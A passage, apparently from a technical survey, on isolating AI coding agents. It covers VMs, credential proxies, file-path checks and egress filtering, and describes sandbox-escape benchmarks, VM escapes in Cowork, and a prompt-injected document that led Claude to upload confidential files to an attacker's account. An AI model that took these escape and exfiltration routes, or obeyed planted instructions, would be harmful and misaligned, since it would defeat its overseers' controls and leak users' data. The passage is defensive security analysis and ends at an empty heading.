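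OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who build their own agents use isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. This isolation is stronger than what Codex uses on a laptop, but a laptop usually has one user, who wants the agent to work on their own files.

Docker's *Security model* describes local sandboxes that run each agent in a microVM instead of an ordinary container. Each microVM has its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's container software. The agent has full administrator rights inside the microVM and can install any software there. By default, the developer's project folder is shared with the microVM, so the agent still edits the real files. Sharing the folder avoids much of the conflict that led OpenAI to reject Microsoft's disposable virtual machine for Codex, although the agent has to use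 tools installed in the microVM rather than those on the laptop.

### Where the harness runs

Anthropic moved Cowork's harness outside the sandbox because a harness there keeps working when the sandbox fails. Commands that the model runs inside the sandbox also can't easily tamper with a harness outside it, which matters if the harness decides when to ask the user for approval.

But a harness outside the sandbox usually has the user's full permissions, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. It also handles web pages, project files and tool results that an attacker may have written. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Rashidi reports that the rules required attacks to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the agent, and excluded those that relied on unsafe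 modes or only persuaded the model to misbehave. One flaw in how Codex handled its input earned $40,000. Some of the attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the companies already knew about.

Add-on tools can further weaken the separation. Both Cowork's local mode and Docker run local MCP servers directly on the host. Docker tells users to treat such add-ons as trusted, because they have the host's permissions regardless of the microVM's restrictions.

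Placing the harness inside the sandbox removes these exposures but gives the agent access to whatever the harness holds. This can happen when a developer runs Codex in a container that blocks the kernel features Codex's own sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests securing the container and turning Codex's sandbox off. It warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including the credentials Codex uses, and advises doing this only with trusted code.

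Anthropic limits the same risk in cloud sessions of Cowork by keeping little of value in the sandbox. Access tokens in the sandbox expire within hours, and tokens for connected services never enter it. A separate proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure checks all outgoing traffic, and would still do so if the agent took over the entire sandbox, including the harness.

### What survives a takeover of the virtual machine

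An agent that gains access to root, the most powerful account on a Linux system, inside a virtual machine can switch off every restriction that the virtual machine's kernel enforces. Only controls outside the virtual machine can then restrict the agent. In May 2026 Anthropic counted six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's local virtual machine and judged that two would still work against an agent with root access. It kept the other four simple because it intended the outer two to provide most of the protection.

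Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI tested what an agent could do with root access. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message, and the agent read and wrote files far outside that folder. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), the Mac's entire disk was attached to the virtual machine with write access, and only the guest's own permissions kept ordinary accounts out of it. A flaw in the guest kernel gave the agent root access, which let it read and write whatever the Mac's logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

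The hypervisor worked correctly, giving the guest exactly what Cowork's designers had attached. In May, Anthropic had written that nothing on the host was visible except the chosen workspace and a settings folder, which was true for an ordinary account in the guest but not for root. The limit on which folders the agent could use therefore depended on the guest kernel, which is the component an agent attacks first.

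Patching the kernel flaw would have stopped this attack. Linux developers fixed the flaw in mid-June, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. But Accomplish AI argued that similar flaws appear regularly, and that a product's copy of the kernel will always be missing some fix. As a more lasting remedy, it proposed attaching only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the rest read-only. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix. The later change to cloud sessions removed the problem for most users, but not for those who still ran Cowork locally. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been affected.

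Docker's design assumes that the agent is root in the guest. The network rules and real credentials stay on the host, and Docker says the only host files in the guest are those in the shared folders. Becoming root therefore gives the agent no additional access. Although this is the vendor's description and not the result of an attack, the design puts the limits in the right place.

Two other reports about Cowork describe attacks in the opposite direction, from the host into the virtual machine. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the company Armadin found that code already running on a Windows computer could become root in Cowork's virtual machine and lift its network limits. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue, because the attacker would already be running code on the computer. On a Mac, several versions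 of Cowork started the virtual machine without checking whether someone had altered its disk image. Exploiting this flaw also required code running under the user's account, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

Anthropic's reply is reasonable for the user's files, since such an attacker could read many of them anyway. But the virtual machine also gives the attacker a place to work unseen by the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers to spot intruders. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The disk image and the service that starts the virtual machine also belong to the trusted computing base, although neither is part of the hypervisor.

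### A second virtual machine as guard

*Airlock*, a design published in November 2026 by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that the agent has already taken over its virtual machine, including the kernel. It also assumes that the host's operating system may be hostile and may even cooperate with the agent, so the agent's supervisor can't safely run in either place. Abdollahi and colleagues put the supervisor in a second virtual machine and use Arm's confidential computing to separate the two machines from each other and from the host.

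The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through two simulated devices, one for each, which the second machine operates. When the test suite reads the customer records, the agent's kernel writes a request into memory that only the two machines share. The second machine identifies the requested file, checks the request against the policy, and either returns the contents or refuses. The policy is stored in the second machine, so an agent with root access to its own machine cannot edit it.

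Network connections work in a similar way. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones when a request goes to an approved destination.

The second machine also logs policies, network connections and file activity, and sends the records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection can't open until the ledger has its record. If the agent later took over the second machine too, it could falsify the log from then on. It could erase only the last few seconds of earlier records, and none of the records of new encrypted web connections.

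The researchers approximated the performance because no commercial processor with Arm's protection was available. They used a small development board and imitated the missing hardware in software. Their baseline was OpenShell running entirely in one virtual machine. An agent called OpenClaw, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, worked through 12 tasks six times in each set-up.

| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock |
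| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (7% more) |
| Average time per task, with the outside log | Not applicable | 95.0 seconds (11% more) |
| Time spent on local work, excluding the model and remote tools | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (33% more) |

The total rose so little because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The number of steps also varied between runs, which makes the totals harder to compare. Airlock was 4% faster overall on the disk-heavy tasks, but it took fewer steps. Local work took 28% longer per step.

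More specialised tests show where the delays arise. Large transfers between the supervisor and the agent ran 51–70% below their normal speed. Most file operations slowed by at most 14%, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, as databases often do, the delay grew to 2.5 times the baseline. The log added about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection, and the average task opened nearly 15 of them.

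Slower transfers would be a small drawback if the supervisor could survive the compromise of both the agent's machine and the host. Airlock's security is less certain than its timings, because the evaluation measures speed and the case for security is an argument from the design. That argument holds only if the processor, its firmware and everything in the second machine work correctly. The second machine runs a full Linux kernel, and the prototype adds about 12,600 lines of new code, most of it in trusted parts. The agent can reach these components only through two devices, which expose much less than a full set of system calls. But the trusted code is still far larger than the monitor Anderson wanted, which was meant to be small enough for people to analyse completely.

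Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attempts to make the system stop working, and misuse of services that the policy permits. They also acknowledge that an agent and a hostile host could still pass information to each other through timing and a few remaining points of contact. Versions for AMD and Intel processors don't exist yet.

### Measuring escapes from containers

How much these differences matter depends on whether models can exploit the flaws. Marchand and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure this for containers. It has 18 tasks, each using a container with a known, deliberately introduced weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in the orchestration software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that runs individual containers, and six in the kernel. An expert rated each task's difficulty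 from 1 to 5. The easiest should take a security professional less than ten minutes and the hardest up to two hours.

Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from a file on that machine. A model that escapes the container is therefore still inside an outer sandbox. The instructions tell the model that it is in a container and should escape, but not which weakness is present. Each model attempted every task five times.

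In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of runs and GPT-5 in 50%. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at the third level of difficulty and in none at the fourth or fifth. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs. Many runs cost about a dollar. Success rates rose steadily as models were allowed to process more text per run.

These scores were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too dangerous to release at the time, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 runs. In all 14 failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had broken it while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues count such crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access. Claude Opus 4.6 failed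 31 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 32, often because they had also crashed the sandbox.

The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per run, against 2.5 million for the first group. Some of the improvement must come from the larger budget, so the rise from 49% to 84% overstates how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.5. This makes little difference to someone who relies on containers, because a determined agent may also get a large budget, and the public tasks can no longer show an upper limit on what the best models can do.

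The benchmark shows that a capable model, told to escape, can find and use known flaws in a container without knowing in advance which flaw is there, but not how often real containers have such flaws. The tasks also had no active monitoring, and many of the weaknesses, some of which date from 2016 or 2017, would already be patched on a well-maintained system. Configuring containers carefully and patching them promptly therefore still help. But the models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login settings left on the surrounding virtual machine. Developers who fix known flaws one by one may overlook similar routes.

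The benchmark doesn't cover escapes through the hypervisor, so its scores don't measure how well a hardened virtual machine would contain Mythos Preview or its successors. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for that case, so the evidence is a collection of incidents. In the Cowork test, the agent reached the Mac without breaking the hypervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped virtual machines through configuration mistakes or software flaws, and an OpenAI report of agents escaping several kinds of sandbox during training. A virtual machine removes the host's kernel from the agent's direct reach, which is a good reason to prefer it to a container, but these cases give no basis for estimating how often it will contain an agent.

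## Restricting files and credentials

Someone has to decide which of the host's files go into a sandbox, whatever kind of isolation it uses. Accomplish AI's researchers reached a Mac's files from Cowork's virtual machine without breaking the hypervisor, because Cowork had attached the Mac's entire disk. An agent may also need to use credentials. Suppose that, once the test passes, the developer asks the agent to install the repaired billing program on the company's rented servers. That job requires the access that the cloud key grants, but the agent doesn't need to see the key itself.

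### Choosing which files go in

A host folder appears in a virtual machine or container only if someone mounts (attaches) it. If nobody mounts a folder containing a cloud key, the key has no path inside the sandbox, so the policy doesn't need a rule about it.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two alternatives to letting the agent edit the real project folder. The agent can work without any project folder from the host, or in clone mode, where the sandbox mounts the project read-only and the agent edits a private copy. The developer later fetches the changes from that copy. In clone mode, even an agent with root access can't alter the original, but it can read all of it, including files the developer has told Git not to track, such as the .env files where programmers often keep passwords. Docker therefore advises storing secrets outside the project folder.

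Cowork's local mode lets users mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option guards against the agent deleting too much during a clean-up, although the agent can presumably still overwrite files. With all three options, the agent can read everything in the folder.

### One file, several names

Policies usually identify files by path, but one file can have several paths. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path. If the project folder contains a link to the cloud key, a check that uses only the link's own path will classify the key as inside the project. Anthropic warns that software must follow links before it checks the path.

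A hard link is a second name for the same file, so there is no redirection to follow. Docker acknowledges that if a shared folder contains a hard link to a file elsewhere on the host, the agent can read and change that file, and path rules won't prevent it. Letter case can also cause trouble, because Macs normally treat .ENV and .env as the same name. And a path that was safe when the software checked it may lead somewhere else by the time the software opens it.

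*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents a sandbox for Macs that checks the file itself as well as its name. The agent can't open project files directly and has to request them from a separate program, the broker. The broker follows any links, compares the resulting path with the policy, and records the number that the file system uses to identify the file. It then opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any links, and confirms that the file it reaches has the same number. If a file has more than one hard link, the broker can't determine its other names, so a person has to approve the read.

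Commey tested this design against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. The attacks covered commands and approvals as well as files.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
| --- | --- |
| List of permitted tools | 66 |
| List of permitted tools and a typical command sandbox | 56 |
| Commey's broker and sandbox | 2 |

The broker also held 14 attacks for a person to review. These counts show that a sandbox can enforce every rule it has and still miss most attacks of this kind. They don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because Commey chose attacks that exploit this kind of weakness and developed the defence alongside them. The stricter checks also interfered with legitimate work. The system completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Its guarantee about files assumes that nothing else changes the project folder during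 a request, which may not be true if the developer has the same project open in an editor.

### Why the default exposes the cloud key

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, even sandboxed commands can read credential files by default, and no built-in list blocks access to those files.

Restricting writes stops the agent from damaging the cloud key's file, but the main danger is that someone copies the key, since a copy works from any computer until the company cancels the key. If the agent can read the key, keeping the key safe requires closing every route out of the sandbox, and a network block closes only some of them. If a command prints the key, the output still goes to the model's provider. A command can also write the key into a project file, which the developer may later upload to GitHub along with the repair.

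Attackers already search developers' computers for such files. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. They did this partly by using AI tools already installed on those machines to look for secrets.

The developer can configure Claude Code to block particular credential files and remove particular environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start and often contain passwords. Claude Code's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so it needs a separate permission rule.

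It is safer to list what the agent may read than what it may not, because mistakes are easier to notice. Forgetting to allow a necessary file makes a command fail, whereas if someone forgets to block a copy of a key, the agent can read it without causing an error. Claude Code lets users block the whole home folder and then allow the project folder within it. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* goes further, letting Codex read only the system files that common tools need and edit the project, but not open the .env files there.

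### Using a service without its key

Because the agent cannot access the cloud key, it needs another way to install the billing program on the servers. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that use secrets, describes the problem as how to let an agent trigger an operation that depends on a secret without giving the agent authority it can reuse.

One approach keeps the key on the host, where a program uses it on request. Programmers already do this with an SSH agent, a small non-AI program that holds private keys and signs messages with them. Docker gives sandboxes access to the laptop's SSH agent by default. Processes in the sandbox cannot copy the private keys, but any of them can request a signature. While the connection lasts, the AI agent can log in to any server that accepts the developer's key and that the network policy allows. It can also sign code changes as if the developer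 had made them.

For web services, a proxy on the host can replace a placeholder with the real credential, much as Airlock's second virtual machine does. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which each web request from the sandbox passes through the proxy, which looks up the credential for that destination in the laptop's password store. Claude Code has a similar option. Supporting Amazon's cloud takes more work because a request carries a signature calculated from the key instead of the key itself, so the proxy has to sign the request again. The proxy has to decrypt traffic and handle real credentials, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

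Even when a proxy hides a credential from the agent, the agent can still do whatever the credential allows. If a cloud key can delete servers, an injected instruction can get the agent to delete them through the proxy. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious message in a public GitHub project led an agent to read the user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every project the user could access, so the attacker only had to get the agent to use it. Preventing this would have required limiting the token to the public project, not just hiding it behind a proxy.

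Some settings also undo part of the protection. Claude Code's proxy will add a hidden credential to requests to every domain the sandbox may contact, unless the user names the credential's destinations. If the user asks Claude Code to hide only the secret part of a file and it can't find that part, commands on Linux can read the real file by default. Docker lets some add-ons pass a real sign-in token into the sandbox.

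Several designs try to limit what the agent can do with a hidden credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare security system that places a proxy beside each AI agent to restrict the number, destination and size of its requests. These limits can slow data theft but won't stop a single harmful request that falls within them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a trusted program on the computer that carries out only narrowly defined actions for the agent. For example, the agent might be able to replace the billing program on one server but not delete the server. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and present a plan for testing it, but report no results.

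Ganesan proposes keeping a separate key for each service in the computer's secure hardware, where malicious programs could not copy it. The user would sign a statement of which actions the agent may take and when that permission expires, and would approve each high-risk action individually. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and accepts that an attacker could still misuse the services the statement permits.

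A third approach gives the sandbox a weaker credential. In Cowork's local mode, the user's credentials stay in the Mac or Windows password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session. The company can cancel this token without affecting the user's access. Unlike a key behind a proxy, the token is inside the sandbox, so the agent can copy it. The copy grants only the token's limited permissions and stops working when the token expires. Some services also tie a token to a second key, so a copied token doesn't work without that key.

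OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes furthest by deleting set-up secrets before the agent starts. The agent then can't use them at all, even for legitimate purposes such as downloading another private library halfway through the task.

Narrow, short-lived credentials are still uncommon. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited access. Large companies have trouble with this too. Researchers found overly broad permissions with AWS's code interpreter, and OpenAI's sandbox failure of July 2026 involved a shared credential.

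### Files that run outside the sandbox

A shared folder also lets the agent affect the host. Many files in a software project contain instructions for other programs, such as commands that the editor runs when the project opens or that Git runs before it saves a change. These programs usually run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions, so commands the agent wrote inside the sandbox can later run without its limits.

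In July 2026 the company Pillar Security published seven findings about this and related weaknesses in coding agents. They affected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

In four of the seven findings, something outside the sandbox acted on a file the agent had written. Cursor's Python extension, for example, looks for Python interpreters (the programs that run Python code) in the project and starts them to identify them. The agent could alter an interpreter, and the extension would run the altered version. Two other Cursor findings involved settings for Git and for automatic commands, and one Antigravity finding involved a task that the editor started automatically.

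The remaining three had different causes. Codex treated a Git command as safe because the command's name suggested that it only displayed information, but some of its options could do more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact Docker's background service, which has broad powers on the host. Antigravity's Mac sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

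Cursor fixed its three individual flaws. OpenAI fixed the Git flaw and paid a reward for a high-severity finding, and Cohen and colleagues list the Docker problem as fixed. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. It did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The attack does need the user's cooperation, but that is a weak safeguard because developers open other people's projects every day.

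Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing certain files, even in folders where the commands can otherwise write. These files include Claude Code's own settings, the commands that Git runs automatically, editor settings, and files that would make Git treat the working folder as a repository in its own right. The user can't exempt one of these files without turning off file protection altogether. Ordinary Git operations sometimes fail because they need to replace a protected file.

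Such a list has to keep up with every program that might read the project. Commey notes that Git and some editors recognise certain folders by their contents, so a rule that protects a folder by name can miss another folder that works the same way. Commey's own rules therefore cover the files that make a folder work as a Git repository or a Python installation.

Docker advises users to review an agent's changes as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger, and warns that the usual comparison of old and new code doesn't show the commands that Git runs automatically. Clone mode makes the review easier because the changes don't reach the host's project until the developer fetches them. Docker also lets several sandboxes share a store of skills, which is read-only by default. If a sandbox has write access, it can change instructions or scripts that an agent in another sandbox later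 uses.

The list of protected files cannot include the billing program's code, because the agent's job is to change it. If the developer runs the repaired program directly on the laptop, the agent's code runs with the developer's permissions and can open the cloud key that the sandbox kept hidden. The developer can avoid this by continuing to run the program in a sandbox.

### Settings that took effect too early

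Pillar found that programs outside the sandbox trusted files that the agent had changed. Claude Code had a similar flaw with files that were present before the agent had done anything. Projects can include Claude Code settings shared by everyone on a team, and some of these settings took effect before the user had agreed to trust the project folder.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe the three flaws, which the security company Check Point reported to Anthropic.

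| Reported | What a project's settings could do | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Run commands when Claude Code started | August 2025 |
| September 2025 | Approve and start the project's own add-on tools | September 2025 |
| October 2025 | Redirect Claude Code's connection to another server, which would receive the user's API key | December 2025 |

Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the first flaw differently from Anthropic, which says that all three took effect before any consent. In their test, the commands ran after they clicked "yes" to a prompt asking whether they trusted the folder. They had been told only that Claude Code might execute files with the user's permission, and no further request for permission appeared, so even on this account the user had not knowingly agreed to run a stranger's commands. The other two flaws took effect before the user answered the prompt.

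A sandbox around the model's commands would not have prevented any of this, because the harness itself read the settings and acted on them. In the third case, the harness sent out its own API key, which lets anyone who has it use Anthropic's models at the owner's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker could also use such a key to access files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace.

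Anthropic responded to the first report with a clearer warning, then changed Claude Code so that add-on tools can't start and no network requests go out until the user has answered it. Agreeing to trust a folder still matters a great deal, because some project settings can loosen the sandbox unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. But a project can't turn off file protection completely or set where the proxy sends a hidden credential.

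### Data that the task needs

Code in the sandbox can't leak data that never enters it, but sensitive data can enter by accident. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on authorised break-ins that an IBM team carried out on two commercial agent products in 2025. The first product's container had access to cloud storage with copies of other projects that used the service. The second product's container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept data between sessions, so one user might find what another user's agent had left behind. The developers had assumed that cloud systems already used for ordinary applications were secure enough for agents.

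The customer records are a different case, because the agent can't fix the crash without information about the record that causes it. The developer might try to give the test suite access to the spreadsheet without giving it to the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines this arrangement for a scientific program with some source files that the agent must not see. The compiler, which turns source files into a working program, has to read them. But the agent starts the compiler from its own command line, and both run under the same user account, so it is hard to give only the compiler access.

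Separating them would still leave some protected information visible to the agent. The compiler's error messages quote lines from the protected files, and the finished program contains numbers from them. If the agent can also edit the build instructions, it can make the build print a protected file in full. An administrator could install stricter controls in the kernel, but the output the agent needs would still contain protected information.

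In the billing program, an error message might quote the customer record that caused the crash, and the agent may need that record to fix the bug. The developer can reduce the exposure by copying only the records that trigger the crash and replacing the names and account numbers, if the crash still happens with those changes. Otherwise, protecting the records depends on limiting where the agent can send data.

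## Restricting network traffic

The strictest way to limit a sandbox's egress (the network traffic leaving it) is to give it no network access. A common compromise is an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks the rest. The operator enforces the allowlist by routing the sandbox's traffic through a firewall or a proxy, a service that can inspect each request and refuse it.

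### The path of an outgoing request

Suppose the billing program needs a software library, and the agent runs a command to download it from a package registry, a public server that distributes such libraries. The policy permits only the registry's domain. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the cloud company Vercel handles such a request in its sandboxes, which are microVMs. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't modify it. Linux automatically redirects the sandbox's connections and name lookups to the firewall, so the command needs no special settings.

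The command first looks up the registry's numeric address by sending the registry's name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server. The firewall checks the name against the allowlist before letting the lookup through.

The command then opens a connection to that address, which the firewall can check against permitted and blocked ranges. The address alone is often not enough to identify the destination, because many websites can share one address.

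Next, the command starts to set up encryption. Its first message normally includes the website's name in plain text, so that a server with several websites can respond for the right one. The firewall reads this name and does its main allowlist check before contacting the registry. If the name is on the list, the firewall connects to the registry and passes the encrypted data back and forth without decrypting it. The registry decrypts the request and sends the library.

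Checking only the lookup would not work, because a program that already has the numeric address can skip it. AWS's *Network architecture* acknowledges this gap in a design that filters lookups. According to a post by cramforce about Vercel's firewall, many companies instead use a web proxy, which covers only web traffic and not, for example, database connections. This approach also requires each program to use the proxy.

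| Stage | What the firewall or proxy can read | What it can't determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name lookup | The requested name | Whether a connection will follow |
| Connection | The numeric address | Which website at that address the program wants |
| Start of encryption | The website's name | What the program will send, and to whose account |
| Encrypted transfer | The amount and timing of the data | The contents |
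| Transfer that the proxy decrypts | The whole request, including any credentials | What the destination will do with it |

The name in the opening message can also differ from the one inside the encrypted request. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that if a hosting company accepts the mismatch, the request can reach a different website on the same infrastructure. Many hosting companies reject these requests, but the firewall doesn't block them by default. Vercel therefore recommends allowing narrow domains whose infrastructure serves nothing else.

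Developers can also accidentally undo a domain rule by permitting a range of IP addresses, because code can then connect to any address in that range regardless of the domain rules. If a policy lists only address ranges, the sandbox can look up any domain name.

### What decryption changes

The proxy must impersonate the registry to read the contents of an encrypted request. Encryption normally prevents this because a program accepts a server only if the server presents a certificate from an authority the program trusts. The sandbox's operator therefore creates a certificate authority and configures the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then present a certificate in the registry's name, decrypt and inspect the request, and forward it to the registry over a second encrypted connection.

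Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a service that creates a new certificate authority for every sandbox and never shares its private key between sandboxes. If sandboxes shared a key, anyone who stole it could impersonate websites to all of them.

Decryption lets the policy distinguish between different uses of the same domain. For instance, the policy could let the agent download libraries from the registry but not publish them. But such rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, if a rule adds a credential to certain requests, other requests to the permitted domain still go through unchanged unless the developer adds a final rule to block them.

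Flaws in a decrypting proxy can expose credentials and private data. On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw in its sandboxes that could send users' credentials to destinations they hadn't approved, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. Vercel limits the exposure by decrypting only connections to domains whose rules require it. Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject the proxy's certificate until someone adds it to that list.

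### The Cowork leak

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave Cowork's virtual machine for a destination that the allowlist correctly permitted. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded another document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded one of the confidential files to Anthropic's own file service, using the attacker's API key. The file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval.

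PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to injected instructions, followed one and sent out customer records by the same route.

Cowork can't function without Anthropic's service, so the service's domain had to be on the allowlist. The proxy compared the destination with the list and let the upload through. The upload was harmful because of the account that the key belonged to, which a filter that checks only destinations can't detect.

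Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because it permits everything the destination can do for whoever sends the request. In this case, adding one domain name added every request the domain would accept, including uploads to any Anthropic account, to the set A of allowed actions. Anthropic writes both that the sandbox worked perfectly and that its custom proxy was the part that failed. The first description is more accurate, since the proxy enforced its policy and the policy allowed too much.

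The same applies to other services. If a developer permits github.com so that the agent can download a library, code in the sandbox can also write to any GitHub project for which it has a valid token, unless something checks the account. The attacker can supply the token along with the instructions.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy in the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests with the token issued for that session. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, so any upload goes to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

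Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers'. An agent with root access in the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the check. In the later cloud version of Cowork, the proxy that checks outgoing traffic is outside the sandbox.

According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was preparing an update to the virtual machine in response to the Cowork test. The session-token check covers only Anthropic's own service, so any other permitted service where an attacker can open an account needs a similar check.

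### Where enforcement failed

Claude Code, AWS and Vercel each had a sandbox that let out traffic users had reason to think it would block. Each gap came from a different mistaken assumption.

#### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox sends commands' traffic through a proxy on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in the sandbox that the researcher Aonan Guan drew attention to in May 2026. Another researcher had found the first, which made an empty list of permitted domains allow all traffic. The setting was meant to block all traffic, and users had assumed it did. Vercel's firewall does block all traffic when its policy is empty. This is safer because a mistake then interrupts the work and someone notices.

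Guan found the second flaw. The proxy and the operating system interpreted certain malformed names differently, so the proxy could approve one destination while the system connected to another. The design relied on both interpreting each name the same way. The same mismatch can occur with file paths.

Anthropic fixed the first flaw on 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available. The second flaw lasted over five months. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own staff had found it and released a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported the flaw.

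Guan objected that Anthropic told its users too little. The second flaw had no public vulnerability number and wasn't mentioned in the release notes. The first had a number, but for a software library that most Claude Code users wouldn't recognise. A team that had set its sandbox to block everything therefore wasn't told that the sandbox had been open for those five weeks.

#### AWS

Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, runs code for AI agents in microVMs. AWS originally advertised its sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in this mode could still look up outside domain names.

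The domain name system passes a lookup to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the name can carry a little data out and the answer can carry some back, even if the code can't connect to the address returned. AWS had assumed that blocking those connections made lookups harmless. BeyondTrust's researchers used lookups to control code in the sandbox and to extract test files from S3, Amazon's storage service, which sandbox mode allows code to use.

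BeyondTrust reported the gap in September 2025, and Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported it in November. AWS released a fix that month, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, AWS replied that the service was operating as expected and permitted lookups so that S3 would work. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access". AWS closed the gap on 15 April 2026.

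Before the final fix, AWS told customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the code to a private network that the customer controls. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* urged customers to move critical data there immediately.

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala tested both modes on 26 April. Sandbox mode refused to look up outside names and could connect only to S3. VPC mode had no route to the internet but still looked up outside names until Gebala added a separate DNS firewall that AWS sells. Gebala did not send any data out through these lookups. AWS's advice mentioned the firewall, but customers who moved to VPC mode without it still had the gap that AWS had just closed in sandbox mode.

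Gebala points out that code in Sandbox mode could in theory use its access to S3 to copy data to storage that an attacker owns, if the code's permissions allow it. That would be much like the Cowork leak, but Gebala did not test it.

E2B, another sandbox service, warns in its *internet access* documentation that allowing traffic to a public DNS server leaves this kind of gap, and its default settings allow traffic to one. Operators can block that traffic without losing access to permitted websites, because E2B reads the website's name from the request and makes the connection itself.

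#### Vercel

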